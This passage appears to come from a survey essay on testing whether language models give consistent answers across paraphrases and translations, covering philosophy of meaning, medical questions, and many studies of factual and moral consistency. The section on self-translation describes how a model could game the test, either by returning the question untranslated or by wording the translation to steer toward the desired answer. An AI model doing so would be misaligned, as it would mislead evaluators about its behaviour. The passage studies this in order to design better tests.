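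People can recognize that two sentences mean the same thing without being able to define sameness of meaning, just as birdwatchers can tell finches from sparrows without being able to define either. Bilingual people, for example, can agree that *Ist Paris die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?* asks whether Paris is the capital of France. If the sentences in most such pairs do mean the same thing, an AI system's matching answers to them can count as evidence of what it means.

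Their reply does not successfully defend the identification claim, because testers still have to choose the questions by their meaning. Quine later argued that there may be no fact about which of several translations is correct. Agreement among bilingual people shows what the questions mean to those people, which may differ from what the same questions mean to the model.

### Who should translate

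Todd proposes self-translation, in which the system under test translates the questions itself, so the tester does not need a list of synonyms. The translation shows which questions the system treats as equivalent, and the tester can then check whether it answers them the same way. If the system uses "should" in an unusual way, its German question may be unusual in the same way, in which case the two questions will still correspond.

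But someone has to check that the system translated the question. If it returned the English question unchanged, it would pass almost every time. It could also pass by choosing German wording that makes the desired answer likely, for example by turning "Should I report my colleague?" into a question about whether reporting a thief is allowed. To rule out both, the tester has to compare the questions, which takes the kind of judgment that self-translation was meant to avoid. That judgment can at least be rougher, since a tester who knows very little German can still see that a question is in English.

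In external translation, every model gets the same German questions, so the models' scores are comparable and no model can make the test easier through its own translation. The drawback is that the translator, rather than the model, decides what counts as the same question.

Using both designs on the same questions would be sensible. If a model's answers match when it translates the questions but not when a professional does, the two German versions must have prompted different answers, and a tester can compare their wording to find out why. If the answers match in neither design, a poor translation is a less likely explanation. Neither comparison proves that the questions mean the same to the model, but each could expose a mistake that the other would miss.

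### Deciding what counts as a detail

A tester could also stipulate that some differences do not matter, such as those in spelling, word order and politeness. This isn't circular, because the tester doesn't claim to have discovered that the sentences mean the same. Stipulation is the only way of creating synonyms that Quine found unproblematic, and Church did much the same with "fortnight". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church held that "sense" has more than one meaning, and that choosing among them is "a matter of convention and expediency".

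Some stipulations are still better than others. One standard Church considered treats two sentences as expressing the same proposition whenever they are logically equivalent. All the theorems of mathematics would then express one proposition. A model that correctly said that 2 + 2 = 4 but got a difficult theorem wrong would count as contradicting itself, when it had only made a mathematical mistake. A standard can also be too strict. Quine remarks that no two expressions have exactly the same psychological associations or poetic quality, so requiring these to match would leave no pairs to test.

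The tester therefore has to choose something in between and should report that choice with the consistency score. "90 percent consistent, ignoring politeness" is a clear result, and another tester can repeat the experiment with a different list of details to ignore. But the choice determines only how the tester marks the answers. If a model's advice depends on politeness and the tester has called politeness a detail, some mismatches will occur because the model treats politeness as relevant and the tester doesn't, not because what the model means is unstable.

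### Defining a sound translation by its objects

Barbiero and colleagues, whose diagram resembles Todd's, try to define a sound translation without relying on a translator's sense of meaning, by connecting words to objects. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the proposal and explains it with the word "red". People can convey the word's meaning by using it or by pointing to red things, and the definition combines the two.

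It starts with a collection of objects and a list of sentences that may be true of them (a single word such as "red" counts as a sentence here). There are two functions:

- β takes a set of sentences and gives all the objects that satisfy every one of them.
- γ takes a set of objects and gives all the sentences that every one of them satisfies.

A concept pairs a set of sentences T with a set of objects M such that β(T) = M and γ(M) = T. Suppose the collection consists of a red 0, a red 1 and a blue 1, and the English words are "red" and "one". Then β maps "red" to the red 0 and the red 1, and γ maps those two numerals back to "red" alone, so "red" and the two numerals form a concept. A sound translation changes the words but keeps the objects. The Latin *rubrum* ("red") is a sound translation of "red" because it is true of both red numerals. *Unum* ("one") is not, because it is false of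 the red 0.

Testers could check this by showing a model a set of pictures and asking which English and which German words apply to each. They could then use only the word pairs that apply to the same pictures. This check would not depend on the answers that the main test later compares.

However, the definition captures reference but not sense. If every animal in the collection has both a heart and a kidney or has neither, then *hat eine Niere* ("has a kidney") is, by this definition, a sound translation of "has a heart". A tester could add imaginary animals that have only one of the organs, but could decide which words apply to them only by relying on what the words mean. Quine found the same difficulty with "necessarily".

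Moral words are harder still. The objects for "should" would presumably be actions, and someone has to decide which actions those are. If the model's own answers are the standard, any mismatch between English and German shows that the translation was unsound, and the model can never fail. If people set the standard, they first have to agree about morality. Barbiero and colleagues note that researchers usually look for sound translations by bringing a model's concepts as close as possible to a reference set. People can supply such a set for colours or animals without much controversy, but probably not for "should".

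### Politeness, "should" and sentences about language

A translator may have to add information, as when choosing between the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie* in German. "Should you tell your neighbour?" doesn't indicate how well the speakers know each other, but its German translation usually will. A model might give franker advice to a friend than to a stranger, and the tester may or may not want to count that as a difference in content. The tester can ask both German versions and compare the answers to see whether the choice affects them. The tester can also avoid the problem by using "I", as Todd's questions do, because "I" is *ich* however polite the speaker is.

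Todd's "should" is harder to avoid. The German verb *sollen* often concerns what someone else wants or has ordered. *Soll ich das Fenster öffnen?* normally means "Do you want me to open the window?", while *sollte*, another form of the same verb, is usually closer to the English "should" of advice. Suppose a manager has told an employee to shred evidence of a fraud. The right answer to "Should he shred it?" is "no". But *Soll er es vernichten?* can mean "Is he supposed to shred it?", and then the right answer is "ja", because those are his orders. Someone who sees only the two answers might conclude that the model's morals depend on the language.

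A longer question would help, such as "Would it be morally wrong for him to shred the evidence?", with an equally explicit German version. In *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs*, Goldstein argues that a faithful translation cannot always be concise. His example is a French speaker who has just discovered that one can be in "Londres" and "London" at the same time. Translating both names as "London" would make the discovery sound silly, so Goldstein's version has to include "the place called 'Londres' in French" and "the place called 'London' in English". This is clearer, but it refers to the two languages, whereas the speaker only used words from them.

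Goldstein also asks how to translate *Cette phrase est en anglais* ("This sentence is in English"). The French sentence is false and its literal English translation is true, so a system that understood both perfectly would give different answers. The word "we" can cause a similar problem, since "the city we call London" refers to the habits of English speakers and a literal French version refers to those of French speakers. Such cases are rare enough for a tester to remove, but they show that literal translation doesn't always preserve the correct answer.

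### Medical questions

People can agree on a translation and still disagree about whether the answers should match. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, describe two positions among researchers. On the consistency view, a correct medical answer depends on scientific knowledge and should be the same in every language. On the adaptation view, the correct answer can vary with the culture or country in which people use the language.

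Many tests of medical AI assume the first view. For example, researchers have translated questions from a Spanish medical licensing exam into other languages and kept the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones, without consulting doctors elsewhere. But medical guidelines differ even between countries that share the same research. The American guideline for deciding who needs treatment for osteoporosis (a loss of bone density) combines a bone scan with a risk calculator of about 10 variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. A chatbot for Indian women lost marks on a test based on American standards because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

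Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two views. At least 75 percent of anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation. Language technology specialists and medical professionals were split, with an average of about 61 percent of the specialists and 54 percent of the medical professionals favouring consistency. Among medical professionals, support for consistency was 65 percent in Germany but only 43 percent in the United States. Because participants had to choose one view, the survey cannot show whether they wanted the medical content to vary or only the way of explaining it. The most common theme in the 44 relevant comments, appearing in 13, was that the content should stay the same while the communication adapts.

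The researchers also surveyed 11 language models, asking each one 20 times in each of three languages whether the language of a question should affect the answer. One model, Aya Expanse, chose adaptation every time in English and German but consistency every time in Spanish.

In terms of equivariance, the two camps can agree on t, the translation of the question, but disagree about t′, the change they expect in the answer. The consistency camp expects t′ only to translate the answer, while the adaptation camp also allows it to replace an American guideline with a German one. A mismatch between the answers could then be a sign that the model has information about both health systems.

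For Todd's purpose, the simplest remedy is to state the country in both versions of the question. If the English and German versions both say they come from "a patient in Germany", the change of language is no reason to apply different guidelines. Stating the country also avoids inferring location from language, which Bui and colleagues warn against, since a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or a village in Oaxaca. It won't satisfy people who think a language carries its own ideas of illness and healing wherever the patient lives. Testers would also still have to work out which questions need the extra detail. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions with one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those whose answers may vary, such as when to begin screening for a disease.

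## How consistent models are on factual questions

Many of the difficulties with translation shrink when a question has one short answer that is the same in every country, such as the year a writer was born. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used such questions for the fullest academic version of the test that Todd describes. They call consistency across wordings and languages "multisense consistency", loosely borrowing Frege's word "sense" for each wording or language. They tested GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the way they ruled out other explanations is still useful for interpreting newer scores.

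### The procedure

1. Ask the model n questions in English and record its answers, r₁ to rₙ.
2. Have the same model translate or paraphrase each question.
3. Ask the model the new versions and record those answers, r₁* to rₙ*.
4. Calculate the share of pairs that match:

C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*)

The function f is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not, and C is the consistency score. For translations, f has to treat "Berlin" and the Italian "Berlino" as the same answer, so the researchers compiled lists of equivalent names. Wrong answers can also match, as when a model gives "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German as the capital of Morocco.

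The model translates the questions itself, as in Todd's version. But here a fixed rule compares the answers, so the model can't pass by grading its own answers leniently.

The languages were English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. The simple questions asked for sums written out in words, atomic numbers, Olympic medallists, writers' years of birth and the cities where companies have their headquarters. GPT-3.5 translated only a template, such as "In what year was the writer [name] born?", so native speakers could check all of the templates. The researchers also used four established benchmarks:

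- PAWS asks whether two similar sentences mean the same.
- XNLI asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
- COPA asks which of two statements is more plausible, given a third.
- Belebele asks multiple-choice questions about a passage.

### Baselines and ceilings

A language model may give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Ohmer and colleagues set it low, at 0.2, and asked every English question twice in identical words. The agreement between those two runs is the same-input baseline. If a model gives the same answer to identical questions 89 percent of the time, a score of 87 percent after translation is little evidence that translation affects its answers.

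Differences in accuracy between languages also limit the score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 in German. Even if all 60 are among the 80, it gets the other 20 right in English and wrong in German, so those answers cannot match. The score can therefore be at most 80 percent. In general, the maximum is 100 percent minus the difference between the two accuracies.

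The score also has a lower limit, which is 40 percent in the same example because at least 40 questions must be right in both languages. A model that is 98 percent accurate in both languages will score at least 96 percent, however it produces its answers. The researchers therefore left the sums and one of the chemistry sets out of their consistency results.

### What GPT-3.5 did

GPT-3.5 gave matching answers to the original and paraphrased versions of questions about Olympic downhill skiing 61.5 percent of the time, against a baseline of 88.9 percent. For example, it named Brigitte Oertli as the 1988 women's bronze medalist in response to one wording and Karin Dedler in response to the other. Its lowest consistency score on a benchmark was 51.2 percent, for the German version of XNLI. On COPA, where it usually chose the right answer, every consistency score was above 84 percent.

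The evidence suggests that bad translation does not explain the inconsistency. Consistency was only weakly related to translation quality, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.21, and keeping only the best translations changed the scores by less than three points. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5's translations of the benchmark material with reference translations from outside, consistency fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points. The effect is small, but it supports Todd's choice of self-translation, because the model's German answers matched its English ones slightly better when it used its own translation.

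The researchers also translated the instruction separately from the text it applied to. On XNLI, consistency was 57.9 percent when only the instruction was in German and 88.5 percent when only the sentences to be compared were. The XNLI instruction is long and has to explain three technical labels, so the score of 51.2 percent probably reflects trouble with the German instruction more than with the German sentences. Belebele has a simple instruction and showed the opposite pattern, with consistency of 94.1 percent when only the instruction was translated and 84.7 percent when only the passages and questions were.

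GPT-3.5 was also less consistent on questions it got wrong in English than on those it got right, and the gap was wider than in the baseline. If the model used one store of facts for all the languages, its errors should carry over between them about as reliably as its correct answers. The researchers inferred that GPT-3.5 had learned some correct answers separately in each language. In line with this, it was almost four points more accurate on questions about Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than on average across the five languages.

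Ohmer and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that GPT-3.5 works out its answers separately for each form of a question. Its two answers matched on 61.5 percent of the skiing questions, but its accuracy was below 38 percent, so it gave the same wrong name both times on at least 23 percent of them. With so many skiers to choose from, two entirely separate processes would seldom produce the same wrong name, although both wordings did share clues such as the year and the event.

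Ohmer and colleagues treat consistency as a necessary criterion for grasping meaning, which is close to the necessity claim. They give little weight to a pass and say that the test can mainly provide "negative evidence", because a model with a perfect score might have mastered each form independently. Todd, by contrast, gives weight to a pass and draws no conclusion from a failure.

### Rewording the question

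Rewording a question still affects models' answers, though models have changed a great deal since GPT-3.5. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that seemed to change the meaning. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs judged that both versions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases. The researchers turned off random sampling, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences in answers.

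GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, had mixed results on 29.7 percent of the paraphrase sets from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and on 7.7 percent of those from MATH-500. Results were mixed if at least two versions of a question led to different outcomes (right, wrong or not attempted). The SimpleQA figure understates the disagreement between answers, because two different wrong answers count as the same outcome.

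Average accuracy hides most of this inconsistency. One small model, Qwen3 1.7B, answered 16.9 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA correctly in their original wording, and a majority vote over the paraphrases gave the same figure. But the original answer and the majority answer had different outcomes for 23.1 percent of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out.

A model can also have a low rate of mixed results because it rarely answers. Llama 3.1 8B had mixed results on only 4.2 percent of the SimpleQA sets, far fewer than GPT-4.1, but it got less than 1 percent of the questions right and declined to answer nearly all the others.

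In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) used 350 sets of five logic questions. Some rewordings, such as a change to the passive voice, should leave the answer the same, while others should reverse it. If the answer to "Is the ground wet?" is "yes", the answer to "Is the ground not wet?" should be "no". The test therefore covers equivariance as well as invariance, and a model that always answers "yes" will fail.

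GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but got all five versions of a question right in only 86.6 percent of the sets. Even a low error rate can produce a figure like this. A model that got each question right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete about 86 percent of the sets. But GPT-5.4's errors were concentrated. It handled the passive voice correctly 98.7 percent of the time but completed only half of the sets built on nested negation, with questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A wrong answer to that question is more likely to come from miscounting the negatives than from not knowing that cats are mammals.

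Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its score on nested negation from 50 to 94 percent but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92 to 20 percent. It began to reply "cannot be determined" to questions with a definite answer. The overall score stayed at 86.6 percent.

Longer answers need a different measure. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) covers 15 questions about bird flu that people had asked online. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times and also reworded each question in five ways. Average consistency was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both repeated and reworded prompts. These scores measure how similar the answers were rather than how many matched, so answers with a high score could still differ on one important detail.

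### Changing the language

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four models 433 multiple-choice engineering questions in Persian and in English. One bilingual engineer translated the questions and another reviewed them. No model's accuracy differed by more than 2.5 percentage points between the languages, so every model could have chosen the same option in both languages more than 97 percent of the time. But GPT-5 did so for only 83.4 percent of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 82.7 percent, while Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so for 74.8 percent.

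In the published counts, GPT-5 answered 56 questions wrong in both languages and chose the same wrong option on 46 of them, or 82 percent. For the other models the share was between 61 and 75 percent, while random choice among three wrong options would give 33 percent. Shared errors like these are harder to explain by separate learning in each language than shared correct answers are, though exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting.

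Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad asked each question only once per language, so they had no baseline for how much answers vary when the input stays the same. They also left web search on. Some of the mismatches may therefore be due to chance or to different search results. A tester cannot use another model's baseline either, because models differ in how consistently they answer identical prompts. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers gave models identical prompts ten times, asking them to answer survey questions as particular people would. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on another.

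Measures of consistency also need to account for accuracy. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested ways to help six models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, recall facts, and measured how consistent their answers were across 13 languages. For example, a model might translate a Japanese question into a language of its choice, work out the answer there, and translate it back. This improved both accuracy and consistency, so the researchers asked whether consistency had risen only because more answers were right.

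The researchers sorted pairs of answers by whether both were right, only one was right, or both were wrong. In an example with invented figures, the answers match in every pair where both are right, in none where only one is right, and in 40 percent of pairs where both are wrong.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40 + 0 + 12 = 52% |
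| New method, if only accuracy changes | 55% | 25% | 20% | 55 + 0 + 8 = 63% |

If the new method actually scores 69 percent, 6 points of the increase are not due to accuracy. Diskind and colleagues found that accuracy did not explain 6 points of the increase for a method that combined answers from many languages, and 4.3 points for one that let the model choose a single language.

However, the gain may be weak evidence about meaning. If a model translates the German and Japanese versions of a question into English before answering, it answers much the same English question twice, so its answers will tend to match for a reason unrelated to how it understands German or Japanese.

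Tests that use only true statements can miss large differences between languages. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made false versions by swapping in other people, places or things. They asked five models to judge the statements in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88.4 percent of the true statements in Korean and 85.4 percent in German. But on one set of plausible false statements, it correctly rejected 58.0 percent in German and only 29.8 percent in Korean. In Korean it called most statements true, including most of these false ones. This 28.2-point difference means its German and Korean verdicts on those false statements could match at most 71.8 percent of the time.

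Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 87.2 percent of the same set in German and 89.2 percent in Korean, but it also wrote the sentences, which may have given it an advantage. Qwen3 8B was similarly consistent on the false statements, but accepted only 50.0 percent of the true ones in German and 40.1 percent in Korean.

The right measure of consistency depends on its purpose. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and reports how many it also judges correctly in another language. A model therefore gets no credit for being consistently wrong, which makes sense for fact-checking. Todd's test has to count errors that are the same across languages, because it concerns what a model means rather than whether the model is right.

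Some mismatches involve no error. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four openly available models the same questions many times in six languages and compared how often each answer came up. The differences were greatest for people's occupations and cities of origin, and smallest for capitals. A person may have two occupations, and a model may give one more often in English and the other more often in Bulgarian. When Manev told one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, to take the perspective of someone from the target culture, its English answers usually became more like its answers in the other language. The model could apparently produce both answers, and the language influenced which one it gave. A tester can reduce this problem by asking for all the correct answers, or by asking whether a particular one is correct.

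Answers can also differ in ways that a consistency score does not measure. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) collected 216 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 12 prompts in six languages. French responses were about 30 percent longer than German ones. The study measured length, format and style, not whether the answers agreed, but responses to one prompt with an ambiguous reference also differed in content. Claude declined to choose an interpretation in all three German runs but chose one without comment in Spanish.

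### The strongest models of late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including the leading public ones, on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four variants four times.

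| Model | Single answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |

These figures understate how reliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. More than half of the families also involve images, which cause most of the errors. On text alone, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent by the strict measure. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. A person with that accuracy and independent errors who answered four variants once each would get all four right only 68 percent of the time.

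The study measures correctness rather than agreement, and some variants have different correct answers. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong when asked in exactly the same words. Much of the rest seems to depend on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, probably just because it was harder than the other three, which caused few problems.

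In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that the researchers had changed, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This kind of error resembles a failure of equivariance. The study did not vary the language, so it does not show how these models would do on Todd's test.

### Whether larger and newer models are more consistent

Models are usually consistent on factual questions, but there are exceptions. One comes from *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems. The paper calls the models agents, but their task was to solve written problems. The eight conditions included the original wording, a reordering of the facts and a version set in a business. A response counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than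 0.05.

The table compares pairs of related models. Higher figures are better in every row, but the measures differ, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Study | Measure | Smaller or older | Larger or newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Same outcome for all paraphrases, school mathematics | GPT-3.5: 68.4% | GPT-4.1: 85.0% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Same outcome for all paraphrases, school mathematics | Qwen3 0.6B: 52.5% | Qwen3 32B: 83.5% |
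| Gu and Chen | All five versions right | GPT-5.4-mini: 60.3% | GPT-5.4: 86.6% |
| Kelly and colleagues | All 16 answers right | GPT-6 Astra: 83.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 92.4% |
| Kelly and colleagues | All 16 answers right | Claude Fable 5.1: 49.7% | Claude Fable 5.2: 73.7% |
| de Zarzà and colleagues | Stable responses | Hermes 4 70B: 50.7% | Hermes 4 405B: 67.1% |
| de Zarzà and colleagues | Stable responses | Qwen3 30B: 79.6% | Qwen3 235B: 69.7% |

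De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile, but their own results for the Hermes models suggest the opposite, and 19 problems are too few to settle the question. A better exception is o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning. It completed 96.9 percent of Gu and Chen's sets, well ahead of GPT-5.4.

Much of the improvement may reflect greater accuracy. Two of the measures in the table count only correct answers, and on the others a more accurate model has a higher minimum score. To find out whether newer models are also more consistent when they are wrong, researchers would have to compare successive models the way Diskind and colleagues compared prompting methods.

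A consistency score on factual questions is less informative as a model's accuracy approaches 100 percent, because correct answers match each other however the model produced them. Ohmer and colleagues likewise say that the test is only interesting where a model has not mastered the task. Testers therefore need questions that models still get wrong, or questions without an agreed answer, including many of the moral questions Todd had in mind.

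## How consistent models are on moral questions

Few moral questions have an agreed answer that could explain why a model's answers match. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), an early study of such questions, used about 8,000 of them on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and gun control. GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrased them and translated them between English and Chinese, German or Japanese. Moore and colleagues put the questions to models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and put some to 165 people.

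For most of the models, the researchers could see the probability of each answer, so they compared probabilities instead of just counting matches. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent for one wording and 40 percent for another. Counting matches would record a mismatch because the preferred answer changed, even though the probabilities hardly moved. The researchers' measure finds the probabilities that lie closest to all the answers (here, 50 percent for each option) and averages each answer's distance from that centre. The result is close to 0 in this example and exactly 0 if the probabilities are identical for every wording. If the model goes from a certain "yes" to a certain "no", the result is about 0.46, the maximum for two options.

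By this measure the large models were as consistent as people, or more so. On sets of related questions about one topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29 (lower is more consistent). But people could answer only "yes" or "no", so every change of answer counted as a complete reversal, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates human inconsistency. The participants saw only English questions about controversial American topics, so there is no human figure for consistency across translations.

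Models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and the human participants showed a similar pattern. The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Someone can think that euthanasia is morally acceptable and also that people could misuse it if it were legal, but those two views count as a conflict because the measure treats every answer as support or opposition. Models were also less consistent on paraphrases of a single controversial question, which the choice of questions can't explain.

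If nearly everyone who writes about a moral question gives the same answer, a model can learn that answer separately in each language, as it can with a fact. Matching answers about euthanasia, on which writers disagree, are therefore better evidence of a stable view than matching answers about murder.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both wordings of a dilemma in 9 or 10 out of 10 pairs, with or without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

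### How much verdicts vary without a change of language

A larger study of rewording used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 of these stories to four models from 2024 and 2025. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

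Van Nuenen and Sachdeva first gave each model every original story three times. The three verdicts were not all the same for 4 to 13 percent of the stories, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. They conclude that these changes are largely within ordinary noise. That is plausible for DeepSeek V3, which changed 8.2 percent of its verdicts after edits and was inconsistent on 13.4 percent of stories when they were repeated, but not for GPT-4.1, for which the figures were 7.3 and 3.9 percent. The comparison also favors the models, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new verdict has to differ from the usual one.

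Changing the narrator's point of view had a much larger effect. When the same conflict appeared in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's customary language, 24.3 percent of verdicts changed. When the story stayed the same but the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8 percent changed. A tester who compares languages therefore has to keep the form of the request fixed, because changes in form may cause more mismatches than the translation does.

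The changes were concentrated in close cases. Across all the edits to the stories, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, while verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 8.9 percent of the time. A low consistency score may therefore reflect the choice of dilemmas as much as the model.

### Separating the language of the dilemma from the language of the reasoning

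A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese also tends to write its reasoning in Chinese, so translating a dilemma usually changes both the input language and the reasoning language. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. In one of their examples, a man's girlfriend of six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the ultimatum when both the story and the reasoning were in English, but supported the parents when both were in Chinese.

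To find out which change was responsible, the researchers also asked for reasoning in Chinese about the English story and reasoning in English about the Chinese one. In this case, the verdict followed the language of the reasoning.

They did the same with 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, using nine models in all four combinations. Two of the nine were also the translators. DeepSeek R1 translated the Reddit posts and Qwen3 translated the Chinese collection, so each set was externally translated for every model except the one that had translated it. The table shows how often the model Magistral Medium blamed the person who wrote a Reddit post.

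| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 46.5% | 38.5% |

Changing the language of the reasoning moved the rate by 16.4 points for English dilemmas and 8.0 points for Chinese ones, an average of 12.2. Changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 0.2 and 8.6 points, an average of 4.4. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit posts and 6.9 on the Chinese collection, while changing the dilemma language shifted it by 3.5 and 3.3. The exact sizes are uncertain because the rates they publish for individual models imply larger shifts on the Reddit posts, about 11 points for the reasoning and 7 for the dilemma. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures, and it also did when the researchers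 repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate.

However, these figures describe how often a model blames people overall, so changes towards severity and towards leniency can cancel out. Todd's test compares answers one question at a time, and by that standard the language of the reasoning does not have a larger effect than the language of the dilemma. On the Reddit posts, changing either one alone reversed about 18 percent of verdicts, averaged across the models. On the Chinese collection, changing the language of the dilemma reversed about 16 percent and changing the language of the reasoning about 13 percent. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make verdicts more lenient, while translating the dilemma changed about as many verdicts but in both directions.

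When both languages changed together, as in an ordinary translation test, between 16 and 32 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The average was 20 percent, or a consistency score of 80 percent. Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with random sampling turned off, so they had no baseline for how often verdicts change when the input stays the same.

Each model falls into one of four categories, depending on whether more than about 21 percent of its verdicts changed on either collection and whether the balance between the two kinds of language effect was similar in both.

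| Category | Verdicts that changed | Balance of effects | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Fewer | Similar | DeepSeek R1 |
| Context-sensitive | Fewer | Different | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, GLM-4.6 |
| Unstable | More | Similar | Ernie 4.5, Qwen3, Nemotron Nano, Magistral Medium |
| Volatile | More | Different | GPT-OSS |

The word "coherent" overstates how consistent these models are. DeepSeek R1 changed up to 17.4 percent of its verdicts, slightly more than Grok 4 or GLM-4.6. The 21 percent threshold is just the median for these nine models, and GPT-OSS falls exactly on it. Li and colleagues call the threshold illustrative and advise others to choose their own.

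They also acknowledge the experiment's limits. It covers only English and Chinese, and only conflicts between people in everyday life. They controlled the language in which a model wrote its reasoning, but not the computation behind it. Changing that language also changed other things. The prompt described the model as a native speaker of English or Chinese, so it may have been role-playing, and its Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as its English reasoning. Some models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among those that nearly always followed it, the gap was smaller, at 5.2 points for the reasoning and 3.5 for the dilemma.

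### Different verdicts from similar reasons

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On dilemmas that people had originally written in English, the English verdict differed from the Spanish one 18 percent of the time and from the Chinese one 21 percent of the time. The models' reasoning varied less. In five of the six languages it was mainly utilitarian, based on how actions affect people's well-being. In Hindi, it was based more on duties and rules.

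The evidence for this contrast is limited. The verdicts come from 13 models, but the analysis of reasoning covers only Qwen3.5 27B, whose reasoning was classified by another model. Several of the prompts also named the moral theory to apply. One described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and a model that follows such a prompt in every language will produce similar reasoning in each.

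Li and colleagues found something similar by a different method. They scored each dilemma for considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness, and calculated how strongly each predicted a model's verdicts. The order of importance was nearly the same in all four combinations of languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The model's overall severity changed most. They conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, which they call a drift in calibration rather than values.

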